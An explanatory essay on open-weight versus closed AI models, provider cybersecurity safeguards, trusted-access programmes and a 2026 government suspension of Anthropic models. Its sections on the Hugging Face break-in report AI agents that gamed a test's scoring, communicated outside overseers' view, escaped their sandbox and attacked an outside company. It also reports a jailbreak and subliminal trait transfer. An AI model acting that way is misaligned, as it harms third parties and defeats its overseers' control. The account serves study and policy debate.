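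Lambert was also puzzled that the leaders were not further ahead. He guessed that the three big American companies were spending about ten times as much as the Chinese laboratories for models that were only a little better. If he is right, getting close to the frontier costs much less than leading it, and high costs will limit the number of leaders more than the number of close followers.

Publishing a model's weights spares others the cost of training that model. They can host it, adapt it or build a product on it, and many do. The number of companies running models for OpenRouter's customers grew from 78 to 131 in a year. But publishing weights does not fund the training of the next model. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all published their weights, there might eventually be fewer companies able to train leading models, because the three would find it harder to earn back what they had spent.

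### Who makes open-weight models, and who pays

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked Hugging Face downloads of about 1,500 models. Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads in total, against 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. Download counts are a poor measure of use, because automated systems may download the same small model thousands of times and a large company may serve millions of people from one copy. But the report found the same trend on OpenRouter, where Chinese models' share of open-model tokens rose from under 3% to over 70% in fourteen months.

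American companies adopted Chinese open models later but very quickly. In 2025, Tully and colleagues estimated that Chinese models made up about a tenth of US companies' use of open models. A year later, Chinese models accounted for 89% of US companies' spending on open models.

Which Chinese company leads depends on the measure. Moonshot's Kimi receives most of the spending, but Alibaba's Qwen had 942 million downloads by March 2026, more than all American models combined, largely because it comes in small versions that run on ordinary machines. Qwen is also the scientists' preference. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles for signs of which models researchers had used. Among papers from 2026 that relied on a single model family, 44% used an open-weight one, and half of those used Qwen. Much of the growth came from researchers at Chinese institutions,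 so Dunivin warns against reading it as a general move towards open science.

Anyone can run a published model without paying its developer, which makes such models hard to fund. Some developers publish models to promote their other products, such as Nvidia's chips. Lambert doubts that this strategy can survive as costs rise, because no company has ever given away a complementary product that cost a trillion dollars to make. Other developers sell hosted access to their own models, competing with every other host, or help customers install the models on their own machines. Lambert is sceptical of the second plan, since a closed developer could do the same. Charities and governments pay for some models, but on a smaller scale. Hedlin notes that open-weight laboratories have reported trouble raising capital, and wants the US government to commit tens of billions of dollars.

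A developer can also change its policy on releasing weights, as Meta did twice in 2026. Meta had been the leading American publisher of weights with its Llama models. In April it launched Muse Spark, its first fully closed flagship (Voss, 2026, *Large Language Models Proved Smaller Can Win*). In August it released a new open-weight model and promised more (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*). In early September it would not say whether it would publish the weights of its latest model, Muse Spark 1.3 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Then in October it published Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters (Chen, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*) and which Meta called the most capable American open-weight model so far.

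In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) judged that more than twenty Chinese open models were better than the best Western one until the week of Meta's release and Reflection's first model, Beam. He judged that these two releases halved the gap between the United States and China. Decisions by two companies had therefore changed the position of a country's open models within days.

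People can keep using an open model after its developer stops releasing new ones, as they did with Llama. Meta released no major Llama model after April 2025, and Tully and colleagues thought this contributed to a fall in open models' share of US enterprise use from 19% to 11%. On OpenRouter, Llama's share of the open-model tokens that Lambert and Brand counted fell from 37% in January 2025 to zero a year later, meaning that no Llama model was still in the monthly top ten. Yet Llama was still the base for about a tenth of new derivative models on Hugging Face in early 2026, and it had 7% of US companies' spending on open models that September. An abandoned open model keeps working, though it slowly becomes less useful compared with newer ones, while a closed model becomes unavailable on a date set by its provider.

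### Whether a downloaded copy changes who has power

Some critics of the big technology companies think that open models do little to weaken them. In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024), David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West accept that publishing a model has real benefits, but conclude that openness alone does not reduce those companies' power. Building and running AI on a large scale also takes computing power, data, workers to label the data and rate the model's answers, and software for developing models, and a few large companies control most of these.

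They go further and argue that openness can increase it. Like Seger and colleagues, they point out that a company gains when outsiders learn its tools and improve its models. Their examples include Meta's PyTorch and Google's TensorFlow, which are free toolkits for building AI models. A company can also use the language of openness to resist regulation.

Events since 2024 support much of this. Customers who leave a closed model for an open one often rent computers from the same companies. Nearly all the businesses on Ramp's model-serving platforms still pay OpenAI or Anthropic. The paper's argument applies less well to the Chinese laboratories. DeepSeek and Moonshot were not among the giants it was written about, and they have received most of American companies' spending on open models. But they still belong to a small group of well-funded developers, and their customers have no more say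 in what they build next.

Supporters of open weights can answer that a downloaded copy lets people leave a provider, even if it doesn't give them influence over it. The economist Albert Hirschman drew a similar distinction in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) between leaving an unsatisfactory organisation and trying to change it from within. Kostanyan compares closed models to renting and open ones to owning, because an owner does not have to accept new terms. Ball calls open weights an "insurance policy" against government control of AI. On this view, open models can be useful even to people who rarely use them, because a provider that knows its customers can leave has a reason to treat them better.

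Being able to run an open model without its developer reduces dependence on a few suppliers, but how much it helps depends on the user. Lambert imagined someone publishing a two-trillion-parameter model far better than any other open one. He guessed that running it as a system like Claude might take 80 servers full of Nvidia's H100 chips, at $100,000 a day (over $36 million a year), plus staff who knew how to build the surrounding software. A large bank could pay that, but a small hospital would have to use a hosting company, and would then rely on that company instead of the model's developer. With several hosts to choose from, the hospital would still be in a better position than a customer of a closed model that only one company sells.

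Open weights remain a useful alternative to closed models only if somebody keeps publishing new ones. A company that downloaded Llama 4 in 2025 could still run it at the end of 2026, but it would be defending itself with a model far weaker than those available to attackers. Widder and colleagues are therefore right that control of computing power and money still matters after a release, even though, as their critics rightly say, the developer cannot later take the released model back from users.

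### Whether many models mean many independent safeguards

A second model protects people best when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a company screens messages with two filters, each built on a different model, and each misses 10% of attacks. If r is the correlation between their misses, the probability that both miss the same attack is

0.1² + r × 0.1 × 0.9.

With no correlation, the two filters together miss 1% of attacks. With a correlation of 0.5 they miss 5.5%, and with a correlation of 1 the second filter adds nothing. The common-cause calculation for provider outages works in much the same way, except that filters can fail together without any breakdown if the same attacks are hard for both models to detect.

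Models tend to make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

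Shashwat Goel and colleagues reached a similar result in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), using a measure that adjusts for accurate models agreeing more often because they are both right. They also found that a model acting as a judge tends to favour models similar to itself, which is a problem for any plan to have one company's model check another's.

Some of this agreement may be harmless, since a badly written question can mislead every model without revealing a shared flaw. Neither study mainly tested safeguards, and two models that fail the same exam questions might still refuse different requests. But attack strings that researchers developed on open models also worked on closed ones, which suggests that safeguards can share weaknesses too.

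Many products contain the same model, so there are fewer suppliers than products. The coding company Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026, and within hours a developer discovered that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). A customer who used Composer 2 and kept Kimi as a backup would have had two versions of one model. Such overlap may be common, because Qwen was the base for 69% of new derivative models on Hugging Face in February 2026.

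The concentration index can take account of this if it groups products by the model underneath. Imagine a company that divides its work equally among ten AI products. Counted by brand, the index is 10 × 10², or 1,000. If five of the products are built on Qwen, three on Kimi and two on unrelated models, it becomes

50² + 30² + 10² + 10² = 3,600.

The company has ten suppliers but, for flaws in the underlying models, the equivalent of fewer than three.

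Distillation can also spread flaws, because the student model may copy its teacher's mistakes and may also pick up traits that nobody can see in the teacher's answers. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a student on the lists. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Teachers trained to behave badly also passed on that behaviour through numbers. The effect did not appear when teacher and student started from different base models, though a student can still copy ordinary mistakes from such a teacher. Hidden traits are therefore a greater concern among the many models built on Qwen than between, say, Claude and Kimi.

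A developer that relies on distillation also needs continued access to the stronger model. Distillation may help explain how Chinese laboratories stay so close on much smaller budgets, which puzzles Lambert. If the crackdown Amodei wants cuts off that access, the open models that customers keep as an alternative may fall further behind. Hedlin proposes that closed companies sell distillation rights to American open-weight developers. Those developers could then plan around a legal supply, but they would be buying it from the same companies they hope to free customers from.

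## When a provider's safeguards decide who can defend themselves

If one AI provider refuses a cybersecurity defender's requests, a second may well refuse them too, because providers block a lot of cybersecurity work to keep criminals from using their models. Defending a computer system involves much of the same work as attacking one, so these blocks also affect defenders. In July 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face ran into them while investigating a break-in.

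### How a provider screens a request

When someone sends a request to a closed model, the provider usually runs it through a classifier, often a smaller AI model trained on examples of harmful and harmless text. The classifier scores how likely the request is to be harmful, and the provider blocks any request that scores above a chosen threshold. The main model is also trained to refuse some requests, so it may refuse one the classifier let through.

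Providers handle flagged requests differently. Anthropic sent requests flagged by Claude Fable 5 to an older model. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI may ask ChatGPT users to review a flagged action, but it stops the whole task for API customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test that helps separate the effect of a model's filters from that of its training. The company gave its models advanced hacking requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its filters on and 2.0% with them off. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI had trained to refuse less, completed 95%. On these requests, nearly all the refusals came from the model's training rather than its filters. The result may not hold for more ordinary defensive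 work, such as reading the record of an attack.

### Why a defender's evidence looks like an attack

To work out what an intruder did, people investigating a computer break-in collect the commands the intruder ran and any malicious programs left behind, and they may ask a model to explain them. An attacker who wanted help improving the same programs would send much the same text. The provider usually can't tell from the text who sent it or why, even if the sender explains, because an attacker can give the same explanation as a defender.

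Defenders sometimes need to write attacks too. A tool that searches for software flaws raises false alarms, and a working attack is often the best proof that a flaw is real.

Security workers had run into these blocks well before the Hugging Face case. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, refused when a writer for AppSec Santa (2026) asked it to explain a malicious program that targeted Claude Code users. Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes a similar refusal and says Anthropic approved him for looser safeguards a few days after he applied. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that by August, many defenders were getting high refusal rates from all the leading models.

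### What a stricter filter costs

A provider can catch more misuse by lowering the threshold for blocking requests, but it will also block more legitimate work. Attackers send only a small share of requests, so wrongly blocking even a small percentage of the rest can stop a lot of legitimate work.

Suppose a provider gets a million requests about cybersecurity in a month, 1,000 of them from attackers. A filter that blocks 90% of attackers' requests and 2% of legitimate ones will block 900 requests from attackers and 19,980 legitimate requests. Only 4.3% of the blocked requests come from attackers. The table compares this filter with a looser and a stricter one.

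| Filter | Attacks blocked | Attacks missed | Legitimate requests blocked | Attacks as a share of all blocked requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose (blocks 70% of attacks, 0.2% of legitimate requests) | 700 | 300 | 1,998 | 26% |
| Medium (90%, 2%) | 900 | 100 | 19,980 | 4.3% |
| Strict (99%, 10%) | 990 | 10 | 99,900 | 1.0% |

Going from the loose filter to the medium one blocks about 90 more legitimate requests for each extra attack it stops. Going from medium to strict blocks 888 more for each extra attack. That might be a good trade if a blocked request only means that a student has to rephrase a question, but not if the request comes from a hospital under attack.

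Averages can hide this problem. Suppose 2,000 of the legitimate requests come from people investigating break-ins, and the medium filter can't distinguish them from attackers' requests. It will then block 90% of them, or 1,800, even if it still wrongly blocks only 2% of legitimate requests overall. Leodex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public* reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That could be true even if they stopped nearly every investigator. Changing the threshold wouldn't help, because a filter that let through 90% of the investigators' requests would let through 90% of the attackers' requests too.

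Long tasks make the problem worse. If an investigator splits an attack record into 100 parts, and the filter has an independent 2% chance of blocking each part, there is only a 13% chance that all of them get through. An attacker needs just one success, and ten independent tries against a filter that blocks 90% of attacks give a 65% chance of at least one. Providers can reduce the attacker's chance by banning accounts that keep setting off the filter, though this may also ban investigators.

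Both leading providers have accepted that their safeguards may hinder some legitimate security work. Dianne Penn of Anthropic said the company was being deliberately conservative when it launched Fable 5, and that this could affect some of that work, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged in September that its limits on Astra would stop some agencies and businesses from fixing flaws.

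### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems that require working attacks on known software flaws. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI turned off the safeguards it applies to customers' requests. It ran the models in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet.

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the problems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents, which are copies of a model working through a task in many steps, rarely gave up on these problems. The agents left one another messages in a place OpenAI had not meant them to use, and 93% of the problems they discussed there were among those 198. Some agents got onto the internet, looked for the answers, and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. On 11 July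 they broke into its systems. An internal research model was responsible for most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident over six days at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were trying to make the test's scoring program accept answers they had got by cheating. The break-in did not improve their scores, because OpenAI's version of the program did not make the check they were worried about. Some agents refused to take part, and one called the break-in "clearly unethical".

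Hugging Face's own monitoring caught the intrusion, and the company shut the agents out on 13 July, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. To find out what the agents had done, Hugging Face's staff needed to analyse a record of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that they first sent the record to leading closed models through APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face did not name the models, but the DeepLearning.AI article identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable.

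The staff then switched to the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. They said the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the record, which included stolen login details, inside the company.

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not yet know the source. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, its staff linked the alarm to Hugging Face the next day, and the company announced its involvement on 21 July.

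### Safety failures inside a closed developer

The break-in is strong evidence that a model can harm outsiders even if its developer never releases it. OpenAI (2026) says it had meant to keep the research model for internal use. The company was also slow to find the problem. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages and getting onto the internet, but the managers who handled a related security incident in early July did not realise that the message board existed. Bostrom had warned that a company may learn that its model is unsafe only when something goes wrong. In this case, Hugging Face noticed first and shut the agents out six days before OpenAI's alarm.

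But publishing the research model would probably not have been safer. After the break-in, OpenAI deactivated the model, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access. It could not have done that to copies on other people's computers.

The safeguards might also have prevented the attack if OpenAI had left them on. In later tests, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into other systems could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. It also estimated that the monitoring system it had in August would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI ran these tests on itself and with hindsight, so they are weaker evidence than a trial by outsiders. Still, they suggest that turning off the safeguards was a large part of the cause, and anyone who holds a model's weights can turn off its safeguards too.

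### How much the blocked requests mattered

The case also shows that safeguards can block a legitimate defender in an emergency, and that an open-weight model can be an adequate substitute. The harm done by the blocks is less clear, because Hugging Face did not publish the blocked requests or say how much time it lost, and it had already detected the intrusion by other means.

Few victims would be as well prepared as Hugging Face, which has staff who work with open models every day and computers that can run them. In the comments on its disclosure, one reader asked whether a company without a powerful AI server would be "flapping in the breeze". Another replied that four small desktop AI machines could run GLM-5.2, but the company would still need someone who could set them up.

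Some supporters of open models drew a broader conclusion. Andrew Ng, in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, pointed out that a closed model had caused the attack, other closed models had not helped the defenders, and an open one had. He concluded that open models make cyber defence easier and so increase safety. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reported that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models do not refuse.

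Ng is right about the sequence of events, but one case can't show how often open models help defenders compared with attackers. Sacks's argument works only if unrestricted American models would add little to what attackers can already do with Chinese ones. That may be true for reading attack records, but it is less likely for the most advanced hacking, where the best closed models have been ahead.

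Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but it wrote that the case "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to choose a capable model that they can run themselves, and to check it before they need it. It also noted that safeguards had blocked the defenders, while no usage policy had constrained the attacker. However, OpenAI later said that the safeguards on its public models would probably have prevented the attack. If so, the same general kind of safeguard that blocked the defenders could have stopped the attacker.

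Many security professionals agreed with the advice to prepare. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of corporate security chiefs reviewed, sets out lessons for other companies. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote it, wrote for SANS, a security training organisation, that "an exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." He meant the process of applying to a provider for looser safeguards.

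### How trusted access works

Since a provider can't reliably tell defenders from attackers by their requests, it can check who is asking instead. In a trusted-access programme, people apply in advance, and the provider gives those it approves a stronger model or looser safeguards.

In the earlier example, the filter could not separate 2,000 requests sent by investigators from 1,000 sent by attackers. Suppose the provider also checks who the senders are, and approves those behind 95% of the investigators' requests and 1% of the attackers'. It can then answer 1,900 requests from investigators and only 10 from attackers. Attackers send a third of all the requests, but only about 0.5% of those from approved senders. The numbers are invented, and a real attacker might steal an approved account, but even imperfect checks can help separate investigators from attackers when no filter threshold can.

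The disadvantage is that defenders have to apply before they need help, and the provider decides whom to admit.

### Anthropic's Project Glasswing

Anthropic began Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It had decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview, its first Mythos model, to the public because of the model's hacking ability. Instead, it gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in usage credits.

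In May, Anthropic reported that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The company could not publish details of most of them, because attackers could exploit any that were still unfixed. Mozilla reported that it had used Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

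Anthropic published more detail about its own search of over 1,000 open source projects. Mythos rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) deserved that rating. The model therefore often overestimated how serious real flaws were.

Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. Many of the reports were recent, but some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up. Finding a flaw does not protect users until someone fixes it and they install the fix. The figure of 10,000 is therefore a better measure of how well Mythos can search than of how much safer the software has become.

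The main argument for starting with large software makers is that their fixes also protect people outside the programme. Anyone who updates Firefox benefits from Mozilla's access to Mythos. But that access does not help a hospital find flaws in software it wrote itself, or investigate an intruder in its network.

In June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing, its cybersecurity program. They came from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose organisations where an attack on their software could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency reportedly got access too, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

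Even so, the programme was small compared with the need. It had about 200 members, while Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Some community and regional banks without access benefited indirectly because larger banks passed findings on to them, according to Quartz (2026).

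### OpenAI's equivalent

OpenAI had started earlier, in February, with a programme described in its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). It later gave vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards. On 10 August it expanded Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the filters from GPT-5.6 Sol for defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber for more advanced work, such as finding new flaws and proving that attackers could use them.

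OpenAI decides whom to admit. It checks applicants' identities, monitors their use and requires them to make legal declarations about their work. From September, it also required individual members to use hardware security keys, small devices that make accounts harder to steal. OpenAI had approved about 2,000 organisations and workspaces when TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* appeared.

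OpenAI restricted Astra further. The public version does some defensive work, such as checking code and repairing flaws, but will not write sample attacks, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Fortune (2026) reported that the first group to get Astra's stronger hacking features included the US government and companies OpenAI declined to name.

### What changed after July

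OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme after the break-in, when the emergency was largely over. Both companies then made it easier for other defenders to get help, although neither dropped its safeguards for the public.

Anthropic's rules changed the most. Its Cyber Verification Program loosens safeguards for approved security workers. In July, according to Anthropic, the programme covered only its Opus and Sonnet models. In October, the company added Mythos and divided the programme into three tiers, which the table compares with OpenAI's two.

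| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Investigating break-ins, analysing malicious programs, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing attack tools | Organisations only, with up to 75 approved users |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only, with up to 25 approved users |
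| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Investigating break-ins, analysing malicious programs, finding and repairing flaws | Organisations and individuals |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Advanced research on flaws, testing attacks | Organisations and individuals |

Defense Access covers the kind of work that Hugging Face needed to do. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets a two-day target for deciding on applications. Even if Hugging Face had applied on the day the agents broke in, it might not have got an answer until the day it shut them out. Approved users may still run into some blocks, so a defender would need to join early and test the model on realistic attack records.

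Unlike running a model locally, trusted access also means sending data to the provider. Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse, though it exempts some organisations. A company that submits a record of an attack may therefore have to let Anthropic keep any stolen login details it contains.

Both companies now also let security firms build their models into products. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how a product can run Mythos in the background and give the customer only a particular result, such as a suggested repair. The customer can't ask the model for an attack, so the provider has less need to check who the customer is. This could help a small business with no security staff, but only with tasks the product's designers planned for.

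Money is another obstacle for small defenders. In August, Anthropic offered $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open source software. OpenAI later announced $1 billion in subsidised access over six months. State and local governments, community banks, charities, operators of critical infrastructure and open source maintainers can register for it, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak*. OpenAI also said it would approve every verified US government body, including local and tribal governments, for Daybreak Blue and charge them half price for usage. It had previously limited this agreement to the federal government.

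### Critics of selective access

One criticism is that private companies now decide who gets the best defences. Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI the "kingmakers" of cybersecurity and reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos. A security firm with access may be able to offer services that its rivals can't match. The AI companies also benefit because they can sell their most powerful models to approved customers while keeping them from the public.

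The software developer Daniel Stenberg called the restricted release of Mythos an "amazingly successful marketing stunt", according to Gizmodo. The restriction brought Anthropic publicity, but Mozilla's results suggest the model was also unusually good at finding flaws. Anthropic could have had both commercial and safety reasons for restricting access.

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, accepts that there are good reasons to give some users more access than others. It focuses on accountability, asking who sets the tiers, whether the criteria are public, and what people can do if they are denied access.

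Anthropic's October rules list the evidence applicants need and the reasons Anthropic may reject them, but some of those reasons leave the company a lot of discretion. For example, Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over its access. A rejected organisation can reapply after seven days, but to the same company. Existing Glasswing members move into Specialized Access for current models without another review, while new applicants face an in-depth review.

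RUSI also worries that countries other than the United States will be left out. Foreign organisations can get access, as Glasswing's international members show, but Anthropic reviews new applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. A European company that wants to test a power grid may therefore depend on both. OpenAI also started its billion-dollar programme in the United States and plans to extend it to partner countries.

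Another objection is that these programmes increase the number of people using models with weaker safeguards. OpenAI acknowledges that such models carry extra risks, from misuse and from the models themselves. The July break-in happened while OpenAI was running such models in-house. The company advises Daybreak members to keep the models away from sensitive systems and the open internet, but some of the thousands of members may be no more careful than OpenAI was.

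The subsidies may also make small defenders more dependent on the companies offering them. OpenAI's billion dollars is credit for its own products, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out. A water company could use the credit to find flaws it would otherwise have missed. But if it builds its security work around Daybreak, then once the credit runs out it will have to pay OpenAI, switch to another model or do without.

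## When access is withdrawn by a provider or a government

A provider that gives a water company access to a model can also withdraw it. This is one of the main safety advantages of closed models, because a provider that learns of a dangerous flaw can switch the model off for every user within hours. But people who use the model for protection lose it at the same time and have no say in the decision.

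### How access ends

Account bans affect the fewest people. A provider that catches a customer planning an attack can close that account without cutting off other customers. It may also ban a security team by mistake, and the team then has to appeal without access.

A change in a provider's terms can also leave some customers unable to use or afford a model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. A hospital that had promised to delete patients' data sooner could not have used the model. Anthropic later planned to drop Fable 5 from its subscriptions and charge for each use, but in July it decided to keep the model in its more expensive plans. In *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, the software developer Willison (2026) attributes the reversal mainly to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

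Providers usually give notice before retiring a model, as OpenAI did for the seventeen models it scheduled to shut down in October 2026. Retirement can improve safety by removing old models with weaker safeguards. However, the replacement may answer differently, so a hospital that tested the old model on its own records has to repeat the tests on the new one before the old one is shut down.

Outages have no such benefit. A service that works 99.5% of the time is down for about 44 hours a year. A hospital could probably cope with 500 interruptions of five minutes each, but a single 44-hour interruption might be dangerous, and the provider's uptime percentage would be about the same in both cases.

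A government order can remove a working model from every customer without notice. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the first such order against a generally available model came in June 2026.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that officials had not objected.

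On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of wording requests that gets round the model's safeguards. At least five other companies contacted the administration that evening or the next morning.

Accounts of 12 June differ. A government official said the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said officials called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat.

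At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Lutnick wrote that the company now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). By about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

The order did not bar Americans from using the models. But under US export rules, the law firm Steptoe explains, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). Anthropic would therefore have needed a licence to serve a German engineer in Texas, or to let its own foreign employees use the models. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for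 everyone, including the American security teams that were using Mythos 5 to find flaws.

Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies. An export control expert said in the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that the department had never used this power before. Other experts doubted that the law applied, because customers use a closed model remotely and the developer does not normally export it. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

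### Whether the danger was real

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might get hold of the models, but the public argument was mostly about the jailbreak. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that these flaws were minor and already known. It also argued that no developer can make a model resist every jailbreak, so applying this standard to everyone would stop all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

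Anthropic later tested whether the jailbreak had given Amazon anything it could not get from other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same attack code.

The government's main complaint was about Anthropic's attitude. In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said the company had not taken requests to fix the problem seriously enough. David Sacks said Amodei had refused to fix it. A source close to Anthropic denied this and said the company had received no details at first. Officials believed the jailbreak unlocked Mythos's full hacking ability, which Anthropic disputes.

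The evidence about the jailbreak itself mostly supports Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and said the researchers had asked questions that defenders normally ask. According to Anthropic, government researchers later tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. But Anthropic itself showed Moussouris the report and did the comparison with other models.

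The administration may also have acted because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, according to a source cited in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). It was unclear which group it was or how it got in, and Anthropic said officials had not mentioned this when they discussed the jailbreak. If the suspicion was right, the group might have been able to use Mythos's full abilities, so it would not matter much that Kimi could reproduce Amazon's results.

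Officials could also argue that they had to act before they knew how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic could restore a suspended model later, but nobody could undo a successful attack on a power grid. That is a good argument for a pause of a day or two, but a weaker one for a longer pause, because defenders lose more each day and investigators have more time to find out whether the danger is real.

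### How access came back

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. More than 100 companies and institutions qualified, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. Customers who used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait a little longer.

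In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on procedures for future models. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

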